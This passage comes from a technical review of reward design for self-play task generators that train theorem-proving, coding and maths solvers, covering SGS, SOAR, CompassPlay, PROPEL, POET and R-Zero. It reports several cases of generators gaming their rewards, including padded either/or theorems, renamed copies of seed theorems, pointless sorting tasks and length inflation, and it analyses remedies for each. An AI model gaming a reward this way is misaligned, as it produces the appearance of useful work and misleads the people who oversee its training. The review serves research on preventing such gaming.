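With the guide, SGS kept improving for 200 rounds. It eventually proved more targets than a related model with 671 billion parameters did in four attempts per theorem. It also proved almost 10% of the 1,346 targets that ordinary reinforcement learning on the targets alone never proved. SGS overtook STP after about a million model outputs, but the two systems differ in several ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the guide's effect.

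### What happened without the guide

When Bailey and colleagues removed the guide's score from the reward, the share of the generator's theorems with an either/or conclusion rose above 80%, compared with less than 10% among the targets. Conclusions also grew to nearly ten times the average length in the target set. With the guide's score included, both measures stayed close to those of the targets.

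In one comparison, the generators with and without the guide worked from the same unproved target theorem about the sides of a triangle. Late in training, the generator with the guide wrote a related theorem that assumed the sides were in order of length, which is one of the cases a proof of the target has to cover. The generator without the guide wrote a convoluted string of alternatives.

The generator without the guide also produced far more theorems that were suitable for training the solver, but the solver proved fewer targets. It should have learned more if every such theorem were equally useful. This is the result we would expect if the theorems were artificially difficult.

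The effect on the solver was much smaller than the change in the theorems. To compare long-run performance, Bailey and colleagues fitted a curve to the share of targets that the solver had proved at least once:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here C is the number of model outputs so far, R₀ is the starting share, and C_mid and B set when and how quickly the curve rises. A is the asymptote, the level at which the curve would eventually flatten out. It was 67.1% with the guide and 65.5% without it, a difference of about 53 of the 3,323 targets.

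These asymptotes are extrapolations. When Bailey and colleagues refitted the SGS curve to random halves of its data, the asymptote had a standard deviation of 1.1 points, so they treat smaller differences with caution. If the fit without the guide is equally uncertain, the difference between the two asymptotes has a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, as large as the difference itself. Removing the last 30% of the data also lowered the SGS asymptote by 1.6%. All these refits use the same training run, so they don't measure how much the result would vary between runs.

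The version with the guide was ahead at every point in training, which is better evidence for the guide because it doesn't depend on extrapolation. But it also makes the cause less clear, because the guide was already helping before the most obvious collapse in the theorems, which came only after about 4 million outputs. Some of the guide's benefit may have come from keeping theorems relevant to their targets instead of keeping them simple.

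### Is an untrained generator safer?

A generator that never trains can't drift toward contrived theorems. Bailey and colleagues tested a frozen generator, as well as one that was trained but not shown the targets. Neither version used the guide.

| Version | Generator trains | Generator sees targets | Guide | Targets proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGS | yes | yes | yes | most |
| No guide | yes | yes | no | slightly fewer |
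| Frozen generator | no | yes | no | fewer again |
| No targets shown | yes | no | no | no more than without a generator |
| Reinforcement learning on targets | no generator | – | – | baseline |

The frozen generator helped at first, but the solver soon mastered the kinds of theorem it wrote. As useful practice ran out, the system ended up doing little more than ordinary reinforcement learning on the targets. In this experiment, the generator trained without a guide still beat the frozen one, despite drifting toward convoluted theorems, because it adapted to the solver.

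The generator that never saw the targets provides the strongest evidence that the right difficulty is not enough to make a problem useful. Its prompt asked for a theorem that was "interesting and mathematically meaningful," and it produced many theorems that were hard but provable. Yet the solver proved no more targets than it would have without a generator. Comparing this version with the one without a guide isolates the effect of showing the generator a target, and that effect was larger than the guide's.

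Bailey and colleagues also looked for signs that the theorems written with the guide were useful. Among the last 300 targets the solver proved, they found that as it got closer to proving a target, more of the theorems written for that target were suitable for training. We would expect this if the theorems were stepping stones, but it could also happen if the solver was improving at that kind of mathematics for other reasons, since both the target and its related theorems would then become easier.

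They expect a fixed guide will not be enough for the hardest problems, because the most useful practice changes as the solver improves. They suggest training the guide to recognize theorems that soon led to a proof of their target.

### When the solver stops varying its attempts

Generator training can also fail when nothing is wrong with the reward. Bailey and colleagues switched the solver's training method to CISPO, which, like GRPO, compares attempts at the same task. The solver's entropy, which measures how varied its outputs are, then fell rapidly.

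A solver with very low entropy writes nearly the same proof each time, so its attempts at a given theorem almost all pass or almost all fail, and solve rates cluster at 0 and 1. The generator gets no reward for theorems with a solve rate of 0. It also gets none for theorems that the solver always proves, because they fall among the easiest 30%. The generator had almost no rewards to learn from, and the whole system did no better than CISPO without a generator.

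The usual method, which trains only on correct proofs of harder theorems, kept the solver's entropy stable, and the generator still produced theorems with a range of solve rates. Bailey and colleagues suspect that the solver and generator support each other, since new theorems help keep the solver's attempts varied. They suggest that a method like CISPO might also work with an entropy bonus or a penalty for drifting from the original model.

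In this failure, the generator rarely receives a reward, so it isn't exploiting one. The failure could easily look like gaming from the outside, because the generator stops producing useful tasks in both cases.

### A graph of theorems

Chen and Li treat contrived theorems as a problem of exploration. Their model is a graph in which each point is a theorem, and an edge can join two theorems only if every solver in some class would find them about equally hard. The generator moves from theorems with known proofs to their neighbors. The model rests on five assumptions:

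- Training starts with a supply of theorems whose proofs are known.
- After training on enough theorems with known proofs, the solver can prove nearly all theorems from the same source, each with a success probability of at least p. The exceptions make up at most a share ε.
- The solver's success probabilities on neighboring theorems differ by at most p/2.
- The generator can list the neighbors of any theorem.
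- The graph is infinite and well connected. In the simplest version, for any finite set of theorems, the number of edges leaving the set is at least 1/κ times the total number of neighbors its members have, for some constant κ.

In each round, the solver trains on the current theorems, and the generator moves from each theorem to a random neighbor. The system discards the neighbor if the solver's probability of proving it is below p/2, where p is its probability of proving the original theorem. If p is one half, for example, eight attempts at a remaining neighbor will produce a proof roughly 90% of the time or more. The solver trains on these new proofs in the next round.

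Chen and Li prove that, if ε is below 1/(2κ²), the number of theorems the solver can prove after t rounds is very likely to be at least

constant × ((1 − ε) / (1 − 1/(2κ²)))^(2t)

This lower bound grows exponentially. In a graph with no loops where each theorem has four neighbors, κ is 2. If ε is 5%, the bound grows by about 18% per round, or roughly fivefold in ten rounds.

The guarantee depends on the connectivity assumption. Suppose a family of theorems has one difficulty setting, and each theorem's only neighbors are the next easier and the next harder one. A stretch of 100 theorems then has 200 neighbors, counting repeats, but only two edges lead out of it. The share of edges leading out shrinks toward zero as the stretch gets longer, so no constant κ works and the guarantee doesn't apply.

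However, padded theorems can satisfy the assumption. If a generator can add any of several clauses to every theorem, including those already padded, the number of padded versions grows exponentially even though the mathematics stays the same. Chen and Li acknowledge that the number of provable theorems is not a sufficient goal, because the theorems could all be closely related, such as increasingly complex arithmetic problems.

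### Measuring diversity on the graph

Chen and Li instead count the theorems within a few steps, τ, of something the solver can prove. In their example, two solvers can each prove six theorems, but the one whose theorems are spread across two clusters has more theorems within reach than the one whose theorems all lie in a single cluster.

To turn this into a goal for the generator, they define a diversity measure on the distribution of training theorems. Draw a theorem from the distribution and take τ random steps on the graph. If q(x) is the probability of ending at theorem x, and π(x) is the share of time that a very long random walk would spend there, then

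diversity = 1 / (sum over all x of q(x)²/π(x))

Chen and Li assume here that the graph is finite. The diversity measure reaches its maximum of 1 when q equals π. Suppose the graph consists of ten equal clusters, and τ steps are enough to spread evenly over a cluster but almost never enough to leave it. Training theorems from only one cluster then have a diversity of about 0.1, while an even mix from all ten has about 1. Chen and Li prove that the guaranteed minimum number of theorems within τ steps of the solver's knowledge rises with diversity.

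Chen and Li's improved generator uses the measure to choose its next step. For each neighbor of the current theorem, it works out where a random walk of τ steps from that neighbor would lead. It then gives less weight to neighbors whose walks overlap heavily and more to those whose walks lead somewhere different. Calculating the overlaps on a huge graph would be impractical, so they show how to train a model to estimate them.

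The benefit can be large in a suitable graph. For example, a graph might have clusters of 100 theorems, with every theorem linked to all the others in its cluster and to one theorem in each of four other clusters. An ordinary random step leaves the cluster only about 4% of the time, because 99 of the 103 neighbors are inside it. For large clusters, the improved generator leaves the cluster about 80% of the time.

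These mathematical results are about idealized graphs, and no training experiments support them. Chen and Li say only that they believe a lack of diversity is related to the contrived theorems in STP and Minimo. Their generator also doesn't adapt to the current solver's strengths, and it can't combine two theorems into a third, as a mathematician might.

Diversity may also fail to prevent padding. The measure is highest when training theorems are spread over the graph in proportion to π, which in the simplest version depends on how many neighbors each theorem has. In a language like Lean, padded theorems could easily vastly outnumber useful ones. If they do, a perfectly diverse generator would produce mostly padding, unless the designers excluded such theorems from the graph.

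## Rewarding improvement in the solver

A varied stream of provable theorems can still be mostly padding, because neither difficulty nor diversity measures whether practice helps. Designers can instead reward the generator for learning progress, meaning the improvement in the solver's performance that training on a task produces. Let J be the solver's performance on a chosen set of test problems, θ its weights before training, and θ′ its weights after training on the task. Then

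learning progress = J(θ′) − J(θ)

The formula doesn't specify the test problems, so designers can retest the solver on the same task or test it on separate problems that represent the skill they want. The table shows how the five specimen tasks score under each choice if that skill is program repair.

| Task | Progress on the task itself | Progress on other programs to repair |
|---|---|---|
| A: walled-in maze | 0 | 0 |
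| B: random test | 0 on average | 0 on average |
| C: longer multiplication | positive | about 0 |
| D: renamed copy | positive until the solver masters the original | same as for the original |
| E: useful repair | positive | positive |

Tasks A and B always score 0 because training cannot change the solver's chance of passing them. But a reward for intermediate solve rates keeps favoring Task B however long training lasts.

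Task C scores well if the test consists of more multiplication problems, and a generator that keeps adding digits can keep the score positive for a long time. Distinguishing C from E requires a separate set of test problems, because neither regret nor the solve rate can do it.

### Curiosity and the noisy television

The idea of rewarding improvement comes from research on curiosity in machines. An agent without a task needs some reason to explore, and one early approach rewarded it for reaching situations it predicted badly, where it presumably had something to learn. But an agent rewarded for prediction errors can watch random static on a television indefinitely, because the next image is always unpredictable. Researchers call this the noisy television problem.

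In 1991, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding an agent for improving its predictions instead of for its prediction error. Static then earns no reward because the error never falls, and neither does a blank wall, because the agent already predicts it perfectly. Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, Frédéric Kaplan and Verena Hafner later applied the idea to a robot. The robot grouped its experiences by similarity, tracked its prediction error in each group, and mostly chose actions from the group where the error was falling fastest.

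Task B creates the same problem for a task generator that the noisy television creates for a curiosity-driven agent. Cho and colleagues' estimate of regret includes a term for prediction error, so, like the early curiosity rewards, it can reward noise that the solver can't learn to predict.

### The price of measuring improvement

Measurements of learning progress are noisy. If a designer compares eight attempts at Task B before training with eight attempts afterward, the difference averages 0 but has a standard deviation of 0.25, the same as in a comparison of two agents' average returns. Reinforcement learning would average out this noise over many updates, but a system that stores only the highest-scoring tasks would not. Some curriculum methods also reward the size of the change in either direction, so that the solver returns to tasks it is forgetting. Task B's reward would then average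 about 0.2, and the noisy television problem would return.

Measuring progress is also slow, because the system has to train a solver to find out whether a task helps. A single task barely changes a model with billions of weights, so designers may train on a group of tasks and give every task in it the same score. A worthless task in a good group then scores as high as the useful ones, and the generator needs many groups to learn which tasks helped.

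*The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) studies language models that tutor a simulated student. It finds that rewarding the tutor for the student's learning may favor either teaching or just giving the answer, depending on how the designers measure learning. A student who has just heard the answer will probably pass a test that repeats the question. The study concludes that a learning-gain reward is the right objective for a tutor but not sufficient alone. It also warns that a tutor trained with only one simulated student may adapt to that student's faults.

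### Training copies of the solver

*Teaching Models to Teach Themselves* (Sundaram, Quan and colleagues, 2026) introduces SOAR, which measures improvement directly. The researchers wanted a model to learn from mathematics problems that it had failed to solve in 128 attempts each. Training on these problems alone provides almost no signal, so they looked for a generator that could write easier problems as stepping stones.

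The generator and the solver both began as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The generator's prompt listed broad topics, such as geometry, but none of the hard problems. One step of its training worked as follows:

1. The generator wrote 256 questions, each with an answer, and the system divided them into four groups of 64.
2. Four copies of the solver trained on each group for ten short updates.
3. Each copy attempted 64 hard problems. Its gain was its accuracy minus the original solver's accuracy on the same problems.
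4. The system averaged the gains of the four copies and gave that average to every question in the group as its reward.

Nobody checked the generator's answers, so copies of the solver sometimes trained toward wrong ones. The system normally reset the solver after each step. But when the average reward over the last three steps exceeded one percentage point, it kept an improved copy as the new solver, so later questions had to help a better solver.

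These gains are so small that they are hard to measure. Solving one more of the 64 problems raises accuracy by 1.6 points, so the threshold for keeping a copy was an average gain of about two thirds of a problem. If a copy solves about 3% of the hard problems, its accuracy on 64 of them varies by chance, depending on which problems are drawn and which it happens to solve, with a standard deviation of about 2 points. Comparing solvers on the same problems removes some of this noise, and averaging over four copies removes more.

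Each full run trained a generator with three billion weights and took 48 to 60 hours on 32 GPUs, or at least 1,500 GPU-hours.

### Improvement against solve rate

To test whether this effort was worthwhile, Sundaram and colleagues trained other generators with the same procedure but a reward based on solve rate. The solver attempted each question 32 times, and the system scored the question with the Absolute Zero reward. Each group of questions received the average of their scores.

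They then trained fresh solvers on 128 questions from each trained generator, together with the hard problems. The table shows the share of held-out hard problems these solvers got right at least once in 32 attempts, with the standard deviation across runs. MATH, HARP and OlympiadBench are collections of competition problems.

| Added to the hard problems | MATH | HARP | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
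| Nothing | 9.6% ± 2.6 | 8.2% ± 1.0 | 6.9% ± 2.7 |
| Questions from solve-rate generators | 14.1% ± 7.5 | 9.6% ± 2.1 | 9.1% ± 5.2 |
| Questions from improvement generators | 19.1% ± 3.7 | 11.2% ± 1.9 | 9.0% ± 4.0 or 11.1% ± 2.9 |
| 128 human-written MATH problems | 21.8% ± 0.9 | 11.9% ± 0.9 | 14.6% ± 1.4 |

Rewarding improvement worked better than rewarding solve rate on MATH and HARP. No generator trained on OlympiadBench, so that column shows transfer. It lists two results for improvement, one for generators rewarded for gains on MATH, which did no better than the solve-rate generators, and one for those rewarded for gains on HARP, which did somewhat better. Extra computation doesn't explain the MATH result, since a solver that trained on the hard problems alone, with four times as many attempts per problem, reached only 12.4%.

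The solve-rate generators were also less reliable. Some wrote very effective questions, but one of the three wrote questions that produced little or no progress on any of the three collections. The eight improvement generators, four for MATH and four for HARP, gave much more consistent results. This difference is only suggestive because there were so few generators. If both rewards were equally likely to produce a failure, a single failure among the 11 generators would come from a solve-rate generator 27% of the time.

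The difference in variety was much clearer. Sundaram and colleagues measured it with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct ideas a set of questions contains. A set of 128 questions from the untrained model scored 34.9. The improvement generators scored nearly as high, at 32.0 for MATH and 34.7 for HARP, while the solve-rate generators fell to 10.8.

The way the rewards treat repetition probably explains much of this. A group's average solve-rate score doesn't change if one good question fills all 64 places. The group's training value should fall, though, because the solver learns less from the 64th version than from the first. Rewarding a whole group for how much it improves the solver therefore discourages repetition without a separate term for variety.

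But this reward did not lead to more accurate answers. When Sundaram and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to check the questions, it judged 36.5% of the improvement generators' answers correct, compared with 55.5% for the solve-rate generators. Slightly more of the improvement generators' questions were well-posed (70.0% against 63.5%). Sundaram and colleagues conclude that, for a solver stuck on hard problems, a coherent and varied set of questions matters more than correct answers. The experiment doesn't show whether the same questions would have helped more with correct answers.

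*All Life is Problem Creation* (NeurIPS 2025) applies a similar reward to mazes. Its generator is rewarded for the solver's gain on a target task. It also receives information about the current solver, gathered by running the solver on a few diagnostic mazes, so it can change its mazes as the solver's weaknesses change. As in SOAR, the best practice problems did not have to resemble the test problems. Solvers learned faster from the generated mazes, which differed from the target mazes, than by training directly on the targets.

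### Replacing the training run with a gradient

*CompassPlay* estimates improvement from the gradient of the solver's loss, without training a copy of the solver. The gradient gives the rate at which the loss rises as each weight increases. A training step moves the weights a small distance in the direction opposite to the gradient.

Let g be the gradient of the loss on a correct solution to a generated task, and let L be the average loss on solutions to the reference problems, with gradient g_ref. After a step of size η on the generated task, the reference loss falls by

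L(θ) − L(θ − ηg)

When η is small, the loss is almost a straight line over the length of the step, so

L(θ − ηg) ≈ L(θ) − η⟨g, g_ref⟩

The inner product ⟨g, g_ref⟩ multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds the results. Substituting this into the first expression gives

improvement ≈ η⟨g, g_ref⟩

If the inner product is positive, a step on the generated task also reduces the reference loss. If it is zero, the step barely changes the loss, and if it is negative, the step increases the loss. The system can calculate the inner product for each task, so 64 questions don't have to share one score.

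CompassPlay doesn't use the inner product itself as the reward, because a task can raise it just by having a large gradient. Suppose a model has only two weights and the reference gradient is (1, 0). A task with gradient (1, 0) points exactly the right way and has an inner product of 1. A task with gradient (3, 4) has an inner product of 3, although most of its step changes a weight that doesn't affect the reference problems. The reward instead divides by the lengths of both gradients, which gives the cosine of the angle between them:

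reward = ⟨g, g_ref⟩ / (‖g‖ × ‖g_ref‖)

The two tasks now score 1 and 0.6. Solutions that surprise the solver tend to have large gradients, but a generator can't raise the cosine just by writing tasks with such solutions, because the cosine measures improvement per unit of distance that the weights move.

In a comparison with one run of each, the cosine scored higher than the inner product over the last quarter of training, averaging 58.3% versus 56.0% on coding and 48.1% versus 45.2% on mathematics. The inner product was ahead on mathematics until about step 160 of 200, so the cosine's advantage may depend on how long training lasts.

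The reward applies only to tasks that the solver sometimes passes and sometimes fails, which excludes Task A. Task B could still score well, because its gradient would come from a lucky answer that might resemble the reference solutions and so have a high cosine. Reinforcement learning would also use similar answers that failed, so the effects of the lucky and failed answers would cancel out on average. The gradient score omits the failed answers, though this matters less when the checker is reliable, as Lean is.

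### A reference set outside the prompt

CompassPlay first tested the reward in Absolute Zero's coding system. The reference set contained 32 mathematics problems with solutions, while the generated tasks were about Python programs. The generator's prompts never included the reference problems.

| Reward for the generator | Coding | Mathematics | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero's solve-rate reward | 56.9% ± 0.7 | 47.7% ± 1.1 | 71 |
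| Cosine with the reference gradient | 58.4% ± 0.2 | 50.4% ± 2.9 | 95 |

The accuracy figures are averages over three runs. The gain is more than three times its standard error on coding, but only about one and a half times on mathematics. Calculating the gradients also takes time. When both methods had used about 69 GPU-hours, the cosine method led by only 1.0 point on coding and 0.7 on mathematics.

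It still used far less compute than training copies. The developers' reimplementation of SOAR took 109 GPU-hours for 20 steps, and by then its accuracy had fallen below the starting model's on both coding and mathematics. But Sundaram and colleagues trained their generators for up to 200 steps, and the reimplementation differed from their method in five ways. The comparison is therefore better evidence about compute use than about whether SOAR works.

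### Copying the seed theorem

For theorem proving, CompassPlay had no separate set of reference proofs. It gave the generator a seed, a theorem the solver had already proved, and asked for a related one. The reference gradient came from the solver's own proof of the seed, so the reward favored theorems whose proofs would change the solver's weights in the same direction as the seed's proof would.

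The seed itself does this perfectly. If the generator changes only the names, the proof barely changes, so its gradient is nearly the same and the cosine is close to 1. The renamed copy can also meet the requirement for mixed results, because the solver may have proved the seed only occasionally.

The developers tracked copying with Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct tokens (words and symbols) that two theorems share divided by the number that appear in either. They counted a theorem as a copy if its similarity to the seed was above 0.8. By iteration 75, 96% of the eligible theorems were copies. For a generator with an ordinary solve-rate reward, the share of copies had fallen below 1% by iteration 40.

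A theorem with a small but meaningful change, such as a different number, could also be highly similar to its seed. The developers therefore audited the theorems from iteration 39 by removing differences in names and spacing. After this, 77.5% were identical to their seeds, so most of the copying was simple renaming, as in Task D.

Their remedy multiplies the cosine by a novelty factor, which is 1 minus the Jaccard similarity between the new theorem's tokens and the seed's. Suppose the seed has 20 distinct tokens. A copy that replaces two of them has 18 in common with the seed, out of 22 distinct tokens across both. Its novelty factor is therefore 0.18, and with a cosine of 0.95 it scores only 0.17. A new theorem of the same size that shares ten tokens with the seed has a factor of 0.67, so it scores 0.27 even if its cosine is only 0.4.

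With the novelty factor, copies stayed below 0.5% from iteration 60 to iteration 150, and the audit at iteration 40 found that 1.0% of eligible theorems were pure renamings. A generator could in principle get around the factor by renaming more tokens, since the factor compares text and not mathematics. The audit would have detected such renamings, but it covered only that one early iteration, and the later copying figures would miss any that changed enough of the text.

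An ablation tested the two parts of the reward. The last column shows how many more target theorems the solver had proved than it had under the solve-rate reward, averaged over checkpoints between iterations 15 and 115.

| Reward | Copies at iteration 115 | Extra targets proved |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine only | 71.2% | +3.1 |
| Novelty only | 0% | −7.9 |
| Cosine × novelty | 0% | +13.6 |

Rewarding novelty alone prevented copying but gave the worst result, so theorems were not useful just because they were different. Rewarding the cosine alone did no worse than the solve-rate reward, even though most of the resulting theorems were copies. This may be because a theorem the solver can prove only sometimes is still worth practicing, even as a renamed copy.

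These differences are small. The 13.6 extra proofs amount to 0.4% of the 3,323 targets, which are the same ones Bailey and colleagues used. Each reward had only one run, with no estimate of how much the counts would vary between runs. After 150 iterations, the solver had proved 2,031 targets with the combined reward and 2,010 with the solve-rate reward.

The saving in computation looks larger. Training with the combined reward took 2,787 GPU-hours to reach the number of proofs that the solve-rate reward reached in 4,652, a saving of 40%. But new proofs come slowly late in training, so a lead of a few theorems can save many iterations, and a second run might give quite a different percentage.

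### When the generator can see the answer it should match

In early experiments, Sundaram and colleagues also found that the generator often just copied the example questions in its prompt, so they removed the examples.

CompassPlay's coding experiment suggests a similar lesson, since its prompt left out the reference problems and its reward had no novelty factor. However, the two CompassPlay experiments differ in more than the prompt. A Python task can't easily be a renamed copy of a mathematics problem, so copying the references would have been harder in the coding experiment even if the prompt had included them.

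Hiding the reference also has a drawback, since Bailey and colleagues' generator helped only when it could see its target theorems. The solver had not yet proved these theorems, so if the generator copied one exactly, the solver would probably fail every attempt and the copy would earn no reward. CompassPlay's seeds already had proofs, which made copying them a safe strategy. So a generator may be able to see a problem without learning to copy it, provided that a copy would score badly.

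### Predicting the solve rate without the solver

CompassPlay still needs the solver to attempt every task, because only tasks with mixed results are eligible. In software, these attempts are often the largest use of compute. Wolf and colleagues avoid them during generator training with PROPEL, which uses a probe to predict whether a task's solve rate is in the target range. This takes much less compute than measuring improvement, but the objective is again the solve rate.

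On tasks about short programs, the target was one to three passes in eight attempts. Wolf and colleagues first collected 22,592 solver attempts to label example tasks, then trained the probe on those labels. For the smaller of two solvers, the probe was right about 65% of the time, averaging its accuracy on tasks inside the target range with its accuracy on tasks outside it. Guessing would give 50%.

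Even this weak prediction doubled the share of tasks in the range, to 20.0%. A generator trained on real solver attempts reached only 14.0%, although it used more than twice as many attempts. This may be partly because eight attempts give a noisy yes or no, while the probe's graded score distinguishes between tasks more finely.

Wolf and colleagues' result on software bugs shows what this measure can hide. They trained a 27-billion-parameter generator and tested its bugs on code repositories it had not seen during training, allowing up to three repair attempts per bug.

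| Bugs in new repositories | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Solver always fixed them | 72.1% | 19.6% |
| Solver sometimes fixed them | 9.8% | 19.6% |
| Solver never fixed them | 18.0% | 60.8% |

The share of bugs in the target range doubled, but the share that the solver never fixed more than tripled. Most of the original bugs were too easy, so the probe may have learned partly to recognize bugs that were harder than usual. Rewarding harder bugs would move many of them past the target range. The solver had at most three attempts at each bug, too few to tell whether an unfixed bug is impossible or just difficult. The figures come from a single training run, with 61 bugs before training and 148 after.

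On the short programs, the sorting tasks that came to dominate the generator's output could also be pointless. One sample sorts a list, computes running totals, and returns the last total. That total is the sum of the list, which doesn't depend on the order, so the sorting doesn't affect the result. The solver passed in two of eight attempts, which put the task in the target range.

To reduce the narrowing, Wolf and colleagues trained two probes and rewarded each task with the lower of their scores, so a task gains little if only one probe's score is inflated. They call this method worst-case optimization.

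| Generator | In range, 3B solver | Top topic, 3B solver | In range, 7B solver | Top topic, 7B solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 10.1% | 32% | 5.3% | 29% |
| One probe | 20.0% | 74% | 12.6% | 67% |
| Lower score of two probes | 17.3% | 69% | 9.8% | 54% |

The remedy only partly worked. With the 7-billion-parameter solver, the most common topic's share fell by 14 percentage points but stayed far above its level before training. With the 3-billion-parameter solver, the drop was smaller than the variation between runs. In both cases, fewer tasks were in the target range.

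A second probe can correct the first one's errors, but many of the sorting tasks really were in the target range. Two accurate probes would both score those tasks highly, and neither would penalize the generator for writing more of them.

Wolf and colleagues therefore tried a second probe that learned from the generator's behavior. They trained it to reject tasks that the original probe had wrongly scored as useful, as well as valid tasks from the topic that had taken over. The generator again received the lower of the two scores. In one run with the smaller solver, 15.3% of tasks were in the target range and the most common topic had a share of 32%, about the same as before training.

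The original probe was still necessary. When Wolf and colleagues used the new probe alone, the generator switched from sorting to very easy text-manipulation tasks. Almost all its tasks were valid, but 99.9% of the valid ones were on one topic, and only 1.8% of all its tasks were in the target range.

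## Rewarding novelty

Once a generator has found one kind of high-scoring task, it has little reason to look for another, as Wolf and colleagues' sorting puzzles showed. Designers often try to prevent this by rewarding novelty, which is a task's distance from other tasks. They may compare a new task only with its batch, meaning the tasks written at the same time, or with an archive of earlier ones. A common score averages the distance d from the new task x to the k most similar tasks, y₁ to y_k:

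novelty(x) = (d(x, y₁) + … + d(x, y_k)) / k

A string of random words is far from every earlier task, so a task can score high on novelty without being solvable or useful. Designers therefore usually combine novelty with another objective, such as difficulty, but the result still depends on how they define distance.

### Different words, same equations

Consider two word problems:

- A farmer keeps hens and rabbits, with 35 heads and 94 legs between them. How many rabbits are there?
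- The motorcycles and cars in a garage stand on 94 wheels. If it holds 35 vehicles, how many are cars?

Both problems have the answer 12 and lead to the equations x + y = 35 and 2x + 4y = 94, so a distance based on solution method would be zero. But the Jaccard distance between them (1 minus the similarity that CompassPlay used) is 0.76, because they share only 7 of the 29 distinct words they contain.

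Word-based distance can also understate how much two problems differ. Suppose a problem asks how many ways there are to paint ten houses in a row with three colors so that no neighbors match. There are three choices for the first house and two for each of the others, so the answer is 3 × 2⁹, or 1,536. Changing "row" to "ring" makes the first and last houses neighbors, so the simple count no longer works and the problem needs a new argument, which gives 1,026.

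Task D, the renamed copy, exploits the first kind of error, which is also the weakness of CompassPlay's novelty factor.

### Comparing tasks by who does well on them

An older approach measures novelty without comparing descriptions. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) trained simulated two-legged walkers on obstacle courses. POET keeps a population of courses, each with its own agent. It randomly changes the courses, discards any that are too easy or too hard for the existing agents, and adds the most novel of the rest. The original version measured how different two courses were using hand-picked features, such as the height of stumps and the width of gaps, which limited it to obstacles its designers had thought of.

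The new measure compares courses by how the agents rank on them:

1. Run every current and archived agent on the course and record its score.
2. Limit the scores to a fixed range, because complete failure and complete mastery are both irrelevant to learning.
3. Replace the scores with ranks, spaced evenly from −0.5 to 0.5.
4. Take the ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance between two courses' lists of ranks. A course's novelty is its average distance from the five nearest courses in the population and archive.

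Wang and colleagues give the example of an agent that walks with one leg raised. It ranks last on flat ground because walking this way wastes energy, but first on a course full of tall stumps because it can step over them. If there are five agents and the other four keep their order, each of those four drops by 0.25 while this agent rises by 1, so the distance between the two courses is √(4 × 0.25² + 1²), or about 1.12.

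A flat course in a different color would have a distance of zero from the original if color doesn't affect the agents. The measure also excludes renamed copies if the names don't affect the solvers, and harder versions of an old task if the same solvers still do best.

It can't distinguish two tasks that need different skills if the agents happen to rank in the same order on both. It also can't detect a skill that no agent has yet, because all the agents fail and their scores are tied. Using it with language models would require a varied group of solvers, but self-play usually has only one, and that solver's earlier versions might rank in order of age on almost every task.

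Random results can look novel too. If chance alone determined the scores on a course, the five agents would finish in a random order. The squared distance between a random order and any fixed order averages 1.25, the same as in the stump example. Giving each agent more attempts wouldn't help if the agents were equally good, because ranking turns even a tiny difference in scores into a difference of a full rank.

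The measure worked well on the walking courses, which had no such random outcomes. With the original types of obstacle, it produced courses as varied and difficult as the hand-designed measure did, though it needed about 82% more computation. It could also handle terrain generated by an evolving neural network, for which there was no obvious hand-designed measure.

With that terrain, the system was still finding new challenges after 60,000 iterations, while the original POET leveled off after about 20,000. A course counted as a new challenge only if it was neither too easy nor too hard for the agents created so far and an agent eventually solved it. Wang and colleagues attribute the original's plateau to its limited set of obstacles, so this comparison tests the terrain more than the novelty measure.

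### A penalty for repeated wording

For language models, a simpler approach is to compare the words. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, trained a generator and a separate solver from the same base model, using no human-written questions. The solver answers each math question ten times, and s is the share of its answers that match the most common one, which stands in for the correct answer. The generator's reward is

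max(0, 1 − 2|s − ½| − c/B)

Liu and colleagues use the same difficulty term, 1 − 2|s − ½|, which equals twice the smaller of s and 1 − s. B is the number of questions in the batch, and c is the number in the question's cluster of similarly worded questions.

The system clusters questions using BLEU, a machine-translation score that counts the short runs of words two texts share. The distance between two questions is 1 − BLEU, and the system groups questions less than 0.5 apart. It splits the text at spaces and keeps capitals and punctuation, so "How" and "how" count as different words. Under these rules, the hens problem and the garage problem share no two-word run, and their distance is nearly 1, the maximum.

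The penalty can be too weak to prevent repetition. Suppose a batch of 128 questions contains one kind of problem told through eight different stories, with 16 questions for each story. Every question has a penalty of 16/128, or 0.125, and earns 0.875 if s is one half. A new kind of problem with s = 0.3 earns only 0.59. The generator therefore scores higher by repeating a familiar kind of problem at the ideal difficulty than by trying a new kind at slightly the wrong difficulty. Since each batch is scored separately, reusing a question from an earlier batch carries no penalty.

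Even so, the penalty helped. When Huang and colleagues removed it, their 4-billion-parameter solver's average score on math benchmarks fell from 49.1 to 45.8. With the penalty, the score still dropped to 46.5 in the fourth round of training, and smaller models started to decline earlier. The solver's most common answers had also become less accurate. But the decline didn't begin at any particular level of accuracy, so Huang and colleagues suggested that a loss of diversity might be another cause.

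### Two re-examinations

*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang et al., 2025), a later paper by a team that included several of R-Zero's creators, tracked the diversity of R-Zero's questions during training. It measured diversity by the variety of two-word sequences. The score fell from 35 to below 20 within 50 steps, then rose again. But the questions were also getting much longer, and longer texts naturally contain more distinct word pairs.

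Yu and colleagues call this reward hacking, because extra words can make questions seem more varied or harder without requiring deeper reasoning. That is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. R-Zero's reward has no term for length or for the word-pair score. The questions became harder for a fixed model, but this doesn't show how much of the difficulty came from their length.

As a remedy, R-Few shows the generator up to five human-written questions before it writes a new one. The length and diversity of the generated questions then stayed stable. With a pool of about 11,600 human questions, an 8-billion-parameter solver averaged 56.7 across nine benchmarks, compared with 53.7 for R-Zero. However, the solver also trained on the human questions, so more varied generated questions may explain only part of the gain.

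Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *R-Diverse*, found a more direct mismatch. As R-Zero trained, its repetition penalty kept falling, which should have meant that the questions were becoming more varied. But when they compared the methods needed to solve the questions, repetition was rising both within each round and from one round to the next. They call this a diversity illusion and describe two forms:

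- In a local diversity illusion, the questions in each batch differ, but the generator returns to kinds of question it used in earlier rounds.
- In a surface diversity illusion, the questions have different wording but require nearly the same reasoning, even within a single round.

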